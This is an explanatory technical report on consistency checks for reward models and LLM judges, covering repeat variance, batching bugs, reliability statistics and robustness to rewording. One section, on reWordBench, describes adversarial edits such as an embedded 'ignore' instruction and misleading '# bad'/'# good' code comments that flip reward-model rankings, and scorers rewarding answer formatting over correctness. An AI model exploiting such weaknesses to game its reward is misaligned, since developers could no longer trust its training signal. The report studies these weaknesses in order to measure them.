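# Cross-sample consistency as a check on reward model scores

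## What a reward model scores, and what consistency means here

A reward model is a machine-learning model that grades text written by a language model. It takes a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and one response to it, and outputs a single number, the score, which should reflect how good the response is for that prompt. Developers use these scores where human graders would be too slow or expensive. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards responses people prefer.

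A reward model's score comes with no unit and no explanation. Suppose a reward model gives 4.2 to the response "100 degrees" under the prompt "At what Celsius temperature does water boil at sea level?" We can't tell from the 4.2 alone whether the answer is good. But we can run the model a second time, rephrase the question, or ask for Fahrenheit instead, and then compare the scores for the same response. In each case, we can say beforehand how a sensible score should behave. These tests are called consistency checks, and the results to expect depend a good deal on how the reward model produces its scores.

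### Training on pairs of responses

Developers usually start from an existing language model, which reads text in small pieces called tokens and builds an internal representation as it goes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, describes the usual way to turn this into a reward model, which is to add a layer that converts the representation at the end of the response into one number. The model has read the prompt by then, so the score depends on both the prompt and the response.

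The training data are comparisons. Annotators see one prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties the scores to the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

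Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ under prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is better than, in the annotator's view", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead for the chosen response gives about 0.88.

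Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is small when the chosen response already leads and large when it trails. With a lead of 2 points the loss is about 0.13, and with a deficit of 2 points about 2.13, so the pairs that the model gets wrong dominate the correction.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 3 produce the same loss as scores of 105 and 103. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't determine how scores under one prompt should compare with scores under another. A prompt offset is an amount added equally to all scores under one prompt, and it doesn't change the loss.

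### Scorers trained on ratings, and LLM judges

Some developers collect ratings instead of comparisons. In the HelpSteer data, which *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses to study data selection, an annotator rates each response separately for helpfulness from 0 to 4. A model trained on such data learns to predict the rating, typically by minimising the squared difference between its score and the annotator's. The training target therefore reflects how good each response is as well as how responses rank. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a later dataset in the same family, argues that if a model learned from ratings, a response it scores 4 on one prompt should be better than a response it scores 2 on another, but that this need not hold if it learned from pairs. This argument is based on the training target, and a trained model's scores may not be comparable in this way.

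Ratings need not come from paid annotators. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, read them off the follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations, which another language model sorted into levels of satisfaction. They train on four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), with a method called ordinal regression. The model estimates three probabilities, namely that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 would give 2.8. Peng and colleagues chose the method because it uses the order of the levels without assuming equal steps between them. (The sum does bring equal steps back in when it comes to reading off the score, since it is the expected value of the labels 1 to 4.)

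Another kind of scorer is the LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) that receives written grading instructions along with the material to grade. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish judges that assess one item at a time, judges that compare two, and judges that order a whole list. The verdict can be a score, a ranking or a label, with or without a written justification. The judge generates its verdict as text, normally drawing each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same input can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. A common way to reduce this variation is to set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero.

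Researchers can get a score from such a judge in more than one way, and the method they choose is part of the measurement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski take the expected value of the rating digit for their open judges, weighting each possible digit by its probability. For two closed commercial models, they ask for the digit ten times and average the answers.

The boundary between reward models and LLM judges is blurred. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building training rewards from rankings, divides reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number directly, and generative ones, which express their preference in text. Developers may train generative reward models specifically for grading, often to write a critique before the score. For consistency checks, generative reward models belong with LLM judges because both write their scores as text. In this report, "reward model" on its own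 means the kind that outputs a number directly.

### Four uses of a score

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models by stage: selecting data, training a language model, and choosing among its outputs after deployment. For consistency, it helps to sort them by how much each use requires of the score.

Choosing the best of several answers requires the least from a reward model. A language model writes, for example, sixteen responses to one prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores for that prompt matters, so a distortion that preserves the order doesn't change which response is returned.

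In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The size of a score matters as well as its rank, because a response that scores far above the average has a larger effect on the update than one slightly above it. A prompt offset cancels if the algorithm compares a response with other responses to the same prompt, but not if it compares the response with an average over a batch of different prompts.

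Filtering data means scoring a large collection of responses and keeping the best part for further training. The textbook has a small worked example, with five prompts and four responses to each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
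| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Selecting the highest-scoring response for each prompt gives responses with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Selecting the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. The second selection makes sense only if the response scored 0.7 under prompt 3 is actually better than the one scored 0.6 under prompt 5. Adding 0.2 to every score under prompt 5 would change the second selection but not the first.

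The most demanding use of a reward model's scores is a fixed acceptance threshold, which accepts every response that scores above a certain value and rejects the others, whatever the prompt. Peng and colleagues say a good reward model should allow this in deployment, though they state it as an aim and do not describe a running system. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026), which studies models that produce text and images together, one training run kept only samples that scored at least 0.5, or 204,181 out of 357,300. Shifting every score by the same amount would not affect filtering by rank, but it can change which responses pass a fixed threshold. A threshold also has to work on responses that arrive one at a time, with no others to compare them against.

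### Two meanings of "consistency"

The literature on reward models has used "consistency" for at least two quite different properties. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean that a reward model matches responses to the right instructions. The paper's Contrast Instructions benchmark consists of pairs of similar-looking instructions that call for different answers. A consistent model scores each answer higher with its own instruction than with the other one. For example, "100 degrees" should score well when the question asks for Celsius and badly when it asks for Fahrenheit.

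Peng and colleagues, by contrast, use "cross-sample consistency" to mean that scores are comparable across different queries, so a 3 means about the same quality for a poem as for a piece of code. They test this on a mixed set of conversations by checking whether responses that pleased users score higher than responses that did not.

A scorer can have one of these properties without the other. It could rank the fitting answer first under every prompt but add five points to anything about cookery, which would make its scores useless for comparing a recipe with a proof. A scorer that ignores the prompt and grades only fluency might give roughly comparable scores across prompts, if fluent responses tend to be the good ones, but it would give a response the same score even if the question switched to Fahrenheit.

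Other papers use "consistency" for still other properties. *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training models that act as agents, defines "scoring consistency" as getting the same reward each time the scorer is run on the same input. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses "prompt consistency" to mean the stability of a judge's evaluations when the wording of its prompt varies.

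In this report, a "consistency check" is any test that changes something around a response and compares the scores before and after. "Comparability across prompts" is the property that Peng and colleagues have in mind. A "prompt swap" means scoring a response under a prompt other than its own, which is the half of Shen and colleagues' idea in which the response stays the same.

### The family of checks

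| Check | What stays the same | What changes | What a good score does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated scoring | Prompt, response and settings | Only the run | Stays |
| Rewording | Meaning of the prompt and quality of the response | Wording or layout | Stays |
| Comparability across prompts | The scorer and the standard of quality | Both prompt and response | Stays level for equally good responses, moves with quality otherwise |
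| Prompt swap | The response | The prompt | Moves: falls if the response no longer answers the prompt |
| Change of rivals | Prompt and response | The other responses beside it | Stays, if the score is supposed to be absolute |

A score is consistent across rewordings if it varies no more than it does when the same input is scored repeatedly. If a judge's scores for identical input range from 6 to 8, a move from 6 to 8 after a rewording is no evidence that the wording mattered. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) defines one variance over exact repeats and another over variants with the same meaning, then divides the second by the first. A ratio above one indicates that presentation changes the score more than chance does.

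Checking comparability across prompts requires outside information about which responses are equally good, because there is no single response whose score one can track. The other checks require less, such as knowing that a rewording kept the meaning or that a swapped prompt calls for a different answer. The check in the last row is informative mainly for judges that see several responses together, since an ordinary reward model reads one response at a time and passes automatically.

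*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the rule behind the last column. A verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the measured quality unchanged, and it should change when an edit alters that quality. The size of an edit doesn't show which kind it is. Rewriting a whole paragraph can leave a scientific claim as well supported as before, while replacing "this river basin" with "all river basins" can make it false. The kind of edit also depends on the criterion, since a change of tone should change a verdict on tone but not one on accuracy.

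Chen and colleagues express the rule as two probabilities. Invariance is the probability that the verdict stays the same after a quality-preserving edit, and sensitivity is the probability that it changes after a quality-changing one. Neither constrains the other. Sensitivity counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction, which is why the prompt-swap row above specifies a fall.

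### Reliability and validity

Reliability is freedom from random error. A reliable instrument gives nearly the same reading each time it measures the same thing. Validity is how well the reading reflects what it is supposed to measure, and systematic error reduces it. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

Researchers often express reliability as a share of variance. The item-response paper interprets a value of 0.7 to mean that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects true differences in quality and 30 percent is measurement error. This share depends on the things being measured as well as on the instrument. A thermometer with half a degree of random error would have high reliability over a year of weather and low reliability over a single mild afternoon. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026)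 similarly argues that a coefficient that looks like a property of the judge can largely reflect the set of responses the judge scored.

Perfect reliability is easy to achieve. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. Similarly, a scorer could return 7 for every response to every prompt. It would pass the tests of repeated scoring, rewording and changed rivals, but it would fail the prompt swap and any comparison between a good response and a bad one.

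## Repeatability when the identical input is scored again

The simplest consistency check is to score the same prompt and response several times with the same scorer and settings, and measure how much the scores vary. An LLM judge's scores can vary enough to change which of two answers scores higher. A reward model's scores usually barely vary, but this is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because a scorer that gave every response a 7 would show no variation at all.

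### Reward models with a numerical output

A trained reward model computes its score without any random steps, so the same tokens should give the same score every time. Rounding still causes small differences. In the 16-bit number format fp16, for example, the nearest values to 4.2 are about 4.199 and 4.203. Because every step is rounded, the final score depends slightly on the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change with the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). In the data-selection study described earlier, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared two numerical formats on two types of GPU, the processors that run these models, and found correlations of at least 0.9996. The two formats therefore rank responses almost identically. But the correlation would be just as high if one format added half a point to every score, which could change which responses pass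 a fixed threshold.

Software faults can change scores much more. A user of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that comes with software for running them, tested one model three times on the same preference data, changing only the batch size. The model's within-prompt accuracy was 42.9 percent with a batch size of one, 47.6 percent with two and 48.0 percent with three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the investigation that followed, which found several separate problems.

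One bug was in the software library, which mishandled batches for reward models built on DeBERTa, an older language model, and gave no warning. Five copies of the same input in one batch received scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. A model of another type gave −1.11 all five times.

Another problem was how the software prepares inputs of different lengths. It pads short inputs with filler tokens and truncates those that are too long, and the library then reads the score at a special token that marks the end of the text. For one model, truncation removed this token. The RewardBench developers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the start of the input. Before these changes, increasing the batch size from one to five raised the accuracy of the model in the user's complaint from 43.1 to 47.7 percent. Afterwards, the same increase in batch size raised it from 46.6 to 46.7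 percent.

Some variation remained. A stronger model's accuracy still rose from 76.4 to 77.6 percent when the batch size increased from one to twenty, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985, although its average scores for preferred and rejected responses moved by less than 0.01. Presumably the pairs that flipped were near-ties, where a tiny change in either score reverses the order. According to Interconnects, an error of 1 to 3 percent in such accuracy figures is unavoidable.

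The chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the response, had a larger effect on the scores themselves. With the wrong template, the average score of the preferred responses fell from 3.61 to 2.68. The input is no longer strictly identical, since the tokens differ. But someone who scores the same conversation with two programs may not notice that the templates differ, and an acceptance threshold of 3 would then pass the average preferred response in one program and reject it in the other.

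So repeated scoring is worth running on a reward model as a software test. It can expose a fault like the one in DeBERTa within seconds, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model has learned to recognise good responses.

### Where an LLM judge's variation comes from

An LLM judge's scores vary because it draws its tokens at random. If the model assigns token $i$ the raw value $z_i$, the probability of choosing that token at temperature $\tau$ is

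$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives a response a 7 with probability 0.3, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.1. The scores then have a mean of 7.8 and a variance of 0.36. At temperature 0.7 the probabilities become about 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05, and as the temperature approaches zero the judge returns 8 every time. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variance but also discards the information that a 7 was more likely than a 9. Taking the expected value of the rating digit at temperature 1, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do for their open judges, gives 7.8 without any random draw.

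If the judge writes a justification before the score, the justification is randomly sampled too. One early word can lead to a different argument and a different score, so the probabilities of each possible score at the end of a single run don't capture all the variation.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much of the variation comes from the temperature. The study was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analyses were on record before data collection began. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000 and at temperature 0.7. A subset of 125 essays also went through the judges at temperature zero. (The pre-registered plan had only the cheaper judges do this, and Sunkavalli later extended it to all eleven judges that were still available.)

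Temperature accounted for between 38 and 100 percent of the repeat variance in this comparison, depending on the judge. One judge became completely repeatable at temperature zero. The judges' average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1000, so the higher temperature mostly added spread and did not make the grading harsher or more lenient. A judge's repeatability therefore depends partly on a setting the user picks, and a reliability figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

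### Three ways to measure the spread

The most direct measure is the variance over repeats. If a judge scores one response $T$ times, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_T$ and mean $\bar r$, the usual estimate is

$$s^2=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-\bar r)^2$$

The scores 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a sample variance of 0.5. Variance depends on the scale, so a variance from a 10-point judge is not comparable with one from a 100-point judge.

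*AgentOmnia* puts the variance on a fixed scale. For $N$ prompts with $G$ responses each, where every response gets $T$ repeated scores $\hat R^{(t)}_{n,i}$ between 0 and 1, it defines scoring consistency as

$$C = 1-\frac{4}{NGT}\sum_{n,i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat R^{(t)}_{n,i}-\bar R_{n,i}\big)^2$$

where $\bar R_{n,i}$ is the mean of the repeats. The factor of 4 is there because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. A number in this range is never smaller than its own square, so scores with mean $m$ have a variance of at most $m-m^2$, which peaks at 1/4 when $m$ is one half. A judge reaches this maximum if half of its runs return 0 and the other half return 1. Multiplying by 4 makes $C$ equal to 0 for a judge that does this on every response, and equal to 1 for a judge that never varies. A pass/fail judge that passes each response in nine runs out of ten has a variance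 of 0.09 and so gets 0.64.

The formula is motivated by reinforcement learning, where noise in the scores becomes noise in the training signal. AgentOmnia's training method computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally good responses receive 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.74 because of noise alone. The last response then has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, the same as if one response had succeeded with a score of 1 and three had failed with 0. A judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 could produce scores like these, and its scoring consistency would be 0.998. So a $C$ near 1 doesn't guarantee a clean training signal. AgentOmnia uses separate measures to check the ranking within each group and the sign and size of the advantages.

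The intraclass correlation compares the noise with the differences between responses:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the responses' long-run average scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance over repeats of one response. This is a reliability coefficient in the sense of the previous section. A value of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variation in single scores would show up again in a new run. That 80 percent can include variation that doesn't reflect quality, such as variation caused by a stable preference for long responses.

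### How much judges vary in practice

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each score two responses to each of 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, at temperature 1. The study used 50 repeats per response, far more than most. The intraclass correlation was about 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. For both judges combined, 44.7 percent of the variance in scores was noise between repeats. Both judges are small, old OpenAI models, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

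The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, the same as in the example with scores of 7, 8 and 9. The two responses to a question differed by less than that on average, by 0.19 points under GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 under GPT-4.1-mini. Distinguishing a gap of 0.36 from zero at the usual 95 percent level requires about 22 scores for each response, and a gap of 0.19 requires about 77.

Yagubyan deliberately chose responses that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Such a narrow range lowers the intraclass correlation. The reported shares imply a variance between responses of about 0.44. If the responses had ranged from poor to excellent, with a variance of 4, the same noise would have given an intraclass correlation of 0.92. The noise might also change, though, since scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary. AgentOmnia's formula, which ignores differences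 between responses, gives about 0.98 for this noise once the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the same judges can look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the measure.

The essay audit found much less noise. Variation between repeated scores accounted for 7.8 percent of the total variance in Sunkavalli's data, or about 9 percent after excluding differences in harshness between judges. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed two scores. The essays varied widely in quality, and the temperature was lower than Yagubyan's, so these results don't establish that the judges themselves were more consistent.

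Yagubyan also had the judges choose between the two responses 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice for that question. About half of the questions produced almost no disagreement, while eight per judge exceeded 20 percent. However, the order of the two responses was random in each run, so the input varied between runs, and a judge that favours whichever response comes first would have changed its choice even without sampling noise.

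At temperature zero, disagreement fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to rounding and batching on the provider's servers, which is plausible because batching also affects reward models. But if the order of the responses still varied in these runs, that could also explain the remaining disagreement.

### What averaging repeated scores achieves

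Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If the runs have independent errors, the mean of $k$ scores has $1/k$ of the error variance of one score, while the differences between responses stay the same. For a single-score reliability of $\rho$, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_k=\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/k}=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With five scores, a reliability of $\rho=0.58$ rises to $2.9/3.32$, or about 0.87, and a reliability of 0.77 rises to 0.94. The returns diminish quickly, so a judge that starts at 0.58 needs seven scores to reach 0.90 and fourteen to reach 0.95.

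The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which can fail for mundane reasons. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent repeated requests through a service that stored earlier answers and returned them again. Initially, 99.8 percent of the repeats were exact copies, so the noise appeared to be zero, and someone who didn't know about the storage would have concluded that the judge was perfectly consistent. The mean of five copies is no better than one score. Anand discovered the problem because the responses had repeated identifiers.

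### Errors that more repeats leave in place

Some errors stay the same in every run. For example, if a phrase in a judge's grading instructions happens to favour responses with headings, averaging a hundred runs with those instructions gives a precise score that is still biased towards headings.

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, handles several sources of error at once. Each source has its own variance, which one divides by the number of times one has sampled that source. For a judge with $n_w$ wordings of its instructions and $n_r$ repeats of each wording, the error variance of the average score is

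$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_w n_r}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance from wording and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from repeats. More repeats shrink only the second term. If both variances are 0.3, ten scores can have very different errors depending on how one spends them:

| Use of ten scores | Error from wording | Error from repeats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, ten repeats | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
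| Five wordings, two repeats each | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Ten wordings, one score each | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Scoring ten wordings once each gives the smallest error, but it can't separate variation due to wording from variation due to chance. Scoring fewer wordings twice each is slightly less precise but makes it possible to estimate the two variances separately.

A test with only one wording can also overstate reliability. Suppose the true differences between responses have a variance of 1, the wording raises some responses and lowers others with a variance of 0.3, and the remaining noise in the mean of ten repeats has a variance of 0.03. The shifts from the wording recur in every run, so they look like real differences between the responses, and the reliability of the mean appears to be $1.3/1.33$, or 0.98. If the score is meant to hold across wordings, the correct figure is $1/1.33$,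 or 0.75.

Anand applies the theory to benchmarks that use LLM judges to compare systems, where a system is a language model with particular prompt settings. The error in comparing systems is

$$\frac{V_{SQ}}{Q}+\frac{V_{SJ}}{J}+\frac{V_{SQJ}}{QJ}+\frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{QJR}$$

for $Q$ questions, $J$ judges and $R$ repeats. Each $V$ is a variance, and $V_{SQ}$, for example, measures how much the systems' relative standing changes from question to question. $V_{SJ}$ measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour, and only more judges reduce its contribution. A judge's general harshness doesn't appear in the formula, because it lowers every system's score equally. It would matter for a fixed threshold.

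Adding questions or repeats therefore cannot raise reliability with a single judge above a certain ceiling. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, Anand estimates this ceiling at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that includes an old model and a deliberately weak one. For the six current-generation judges, it is about 0.80, with a 95 percent interval of 0.68 to 0.87. These estimates are for judges scoring one response at a time on Anand's general rubric. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, they agreed far more on how the systems compared, and the estimated ceiling rose to 0.99.

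An evaluation can use several judges without making more judge calls. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls, using five models as judges. When one randomly chosen judge scored everything once, differences in harshness between the judges accounted for over 94 percent of the variance in a benchmark score. They propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses and the differences cancel. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51 percent of trials, and rotation reduced this to 20 percent. Rotation only recovers the panel's average score, so an error that all five judges share would remain.

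### Reliability coefficients that describe the responses

Running a judge repeatedly costs money, but some older statistics give a reliability figure from a single run. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* tests three of them on 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer may or may not contain. The paper constructs the answers from these claims, so the correct verdicts are known. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced usable output for 180 answers, and 4.7 percent of its verdicts were wrong.

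The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how well the items on a checklist agree with one another. For $K$ items it is

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. It is high if answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others. No term in it refers to the judge. The dependability index $\Phi(\lambda)$ describes how far total scores lie from a pass mark relative to their error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail decision matches the answer's "true" score, which it defines over a larger imagined pool of checklist items. With a pass mark of five items for the last two, the results were:

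| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

These statistics do not measure the judge's accuracy. If they did, the error-free verdicts would score 1. Instead, the error-free verdicts score about the same as the judge's verdicts, and lower on two of the three statistics. The judge's pass or fail decisions were right 92.8 percent of the time.

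KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers vary in quality here. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.7 percent, it rose from 0.01 for answers of similar quality to 0.68 for answers of widely varying quality. The judge's errors can also raise or lower it. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52. The dependability index is unsuitable for a different reason, because it is a ratio of squared distances, not the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy counts the choice of checklist items as a source of error, which is appropriate for estimating whether an answer would pass a different checklist, but not for checking whether the judge applied this one correctly.

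The experiment has one judge and usable answers from only 13 questions, so the near-perfect match on KR-20 is partly luck. The paper gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.07 for the difference. But the argument that these statistics can't isolate the judge follows from their formulas, so it doesn't depend on an exact match. It also applies to the rule in the item-response study mentioned earlier that a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because the same judge could score below 0.7 on one set of responses and above it on another.

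The paper recommends reporting the spread of the responses next to any reliability coefficient, and computing the same coefficient on the correct verdicts where they are available. It also recommends describing the judge itself by the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects checklist items.

Repeated scoring doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores on two runs, for a reliability of 1.000, but a bad judge could have done the same. The paper proposes varying the wording of the instructions instead, and simulates a judge whose scores never change as long as its instructions stay the same. Three wordings were enough to show that the scores depended on the wording, with an average reliability of 0.87. But three were too few to measure this dependence well in any one study, since the middle 90 percent of simulated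 studies gave reliabilities from 0.67 to 0.99.

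## Invariance to rewording

A score that stays the same over a hundred repeats can still depend on how someone phrased the question. The invariance check changes the wording of the prompt or the response, keeps the task and the content the same, and compares the scores. In its strict form, the scores should match. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reworded versions $\tilde x$ and $\tilde y$, this means

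$$r(\tilde x,\tilde y)\approx r(x,y)$$

The weaker form only requires that the better of two responses still scores higher after the rewording.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses the weaker form, because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Putting quotation marks around a response doesn't change its meaning but makes it look worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses get quotation marks, both look worse by the same amount, so their order should stay the same.

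### Three measures of a change

There are three common ways to summarise what a rewording does to a set of scores. The mean absolute shift is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. The signed shift is the average change with its direction, so increases and decreases cancel. The third measure is the share of response pairs that change order. In this invented example, two responses to one prompt score 4.0 and 3.8 under the original wording, and three rewordings affect them differently:

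| Effect of the rewording | Response A | Response B | Mean absolute shift | Signed shift | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original wording) | 4.0 | 3.8 | | | A first |
| Both scores drop | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | A first |
| The gap widens | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A first |
| The scores trade places | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | B first |

The smallest shift in the table is the only one that changes the order. In general, if no score moves by more than $s$, a pair can change order only if its scores start no more than $2s$ apart.

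The relevant measure depends on how the scores are used. A system that returns the best of several answers is unaffected when both scores drop by a full point, but a system with an acceptance threshold of 3.5 would now reject both responses. In reinforcement learning, the widened gap matters too.

### Accuracy after 28 kinds of edit

Wu and colleagues edited RewardBench's response pairs in 28 ways. Nine edits use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or telling the model to ignore a piece of text. Ten imitate noise that occurs in practice, including paraphrases, typos and speech-recognition errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. The researchers then ran the edited pairs through ten of the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven output a number directly, and three are generative models that choose between two responses.

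The measure is the fall in within-prompt accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The table shows some of the results for two models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork-8B" below) and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B ("URM"):

| Edit | Skywork-8B, before → after | URM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91 → 92% | 87 → 86% |
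| One word deleted from each text | 91 → 89% | 85 → 85% |
| Typos with neighbouring keys | 91 → 87% | 85 → 84% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both responses | 91 → 75% | 85 → 73% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59% | 84 → 60% |
| Better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82% | 87 → 44% |
| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics) | 95 → 73% | 98 → 91% |
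| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93 → 22% | 86 → 15% |

The quotation marks were among the mildest edits, with effects ranging from a fall of 2 points to a gain of 4 across all ten models. The misleading code comments lowered accuracy the most overall, by 35 to 86 points, even though they don't change what the programs do. The worst-hit model fell from 96 to 10 percent. Adding "# bad" to both programs left Skywork-8B's accuracy at 93 percent, so clutter doesn't explain the fall, at least for that model. It seems to treat the comments as judgments of the code.

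The mathematics edit shows one way such a weakness can arise. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the scores of correct solutions fell and those of incorrect ones rose, which suggests that the models had partly learned to reward the box. A model that rewards the box can get high accuracy on the original benchmark without checking any mathematics.

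Typos harmed most models less than paraphrases did, although a paraphrase usually reads better. This is possibly because a typo leaves most of the response unchanged, while a paraphrase replaces nearly all of the phrasing the model might have been relying on. The lookalike letters also fit this explanation, because they look the same to a reader but give the reward model different tokens.

The fall in accuracy understates how many rankings change, because some pairs go from wrong to right. Skywork-8B's accuracy fell by 16 points under paraphrase, so at least 16 percent of its rankings changed. The total could be as high as 34 percent, if paraphrasing corrected all of the 9 percent of pairs the model had ranked wrongly and reversed another 25 percent it had ranked correctly. Accuracy can even rise when a model fails the check. The accuracy of QRM, another 8B model, rose from 71 to 83 percent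 when a string of phrases like "and true is true" followed each text, so at least 12 percent of its rankings changed.

Wu and colleagues also found that several edits changed raw scores a lot but barely changed accuracy, which they point out could make reinforcement learning unstable. Of the seven numerical models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark accuracy may choose a different one after a change of wording.

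### Rewording only the prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report much more stable scores. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, write three rewordings of each prompt in the validation part of HelpSteer2, and scored the original responses under each. The responses themselves stayed exactly the same. They then calculated

$$\text{reliability}=1-\frac{\text{variance of one response's scores over the three rewordings}}{\text{total variance of the scores}}$$

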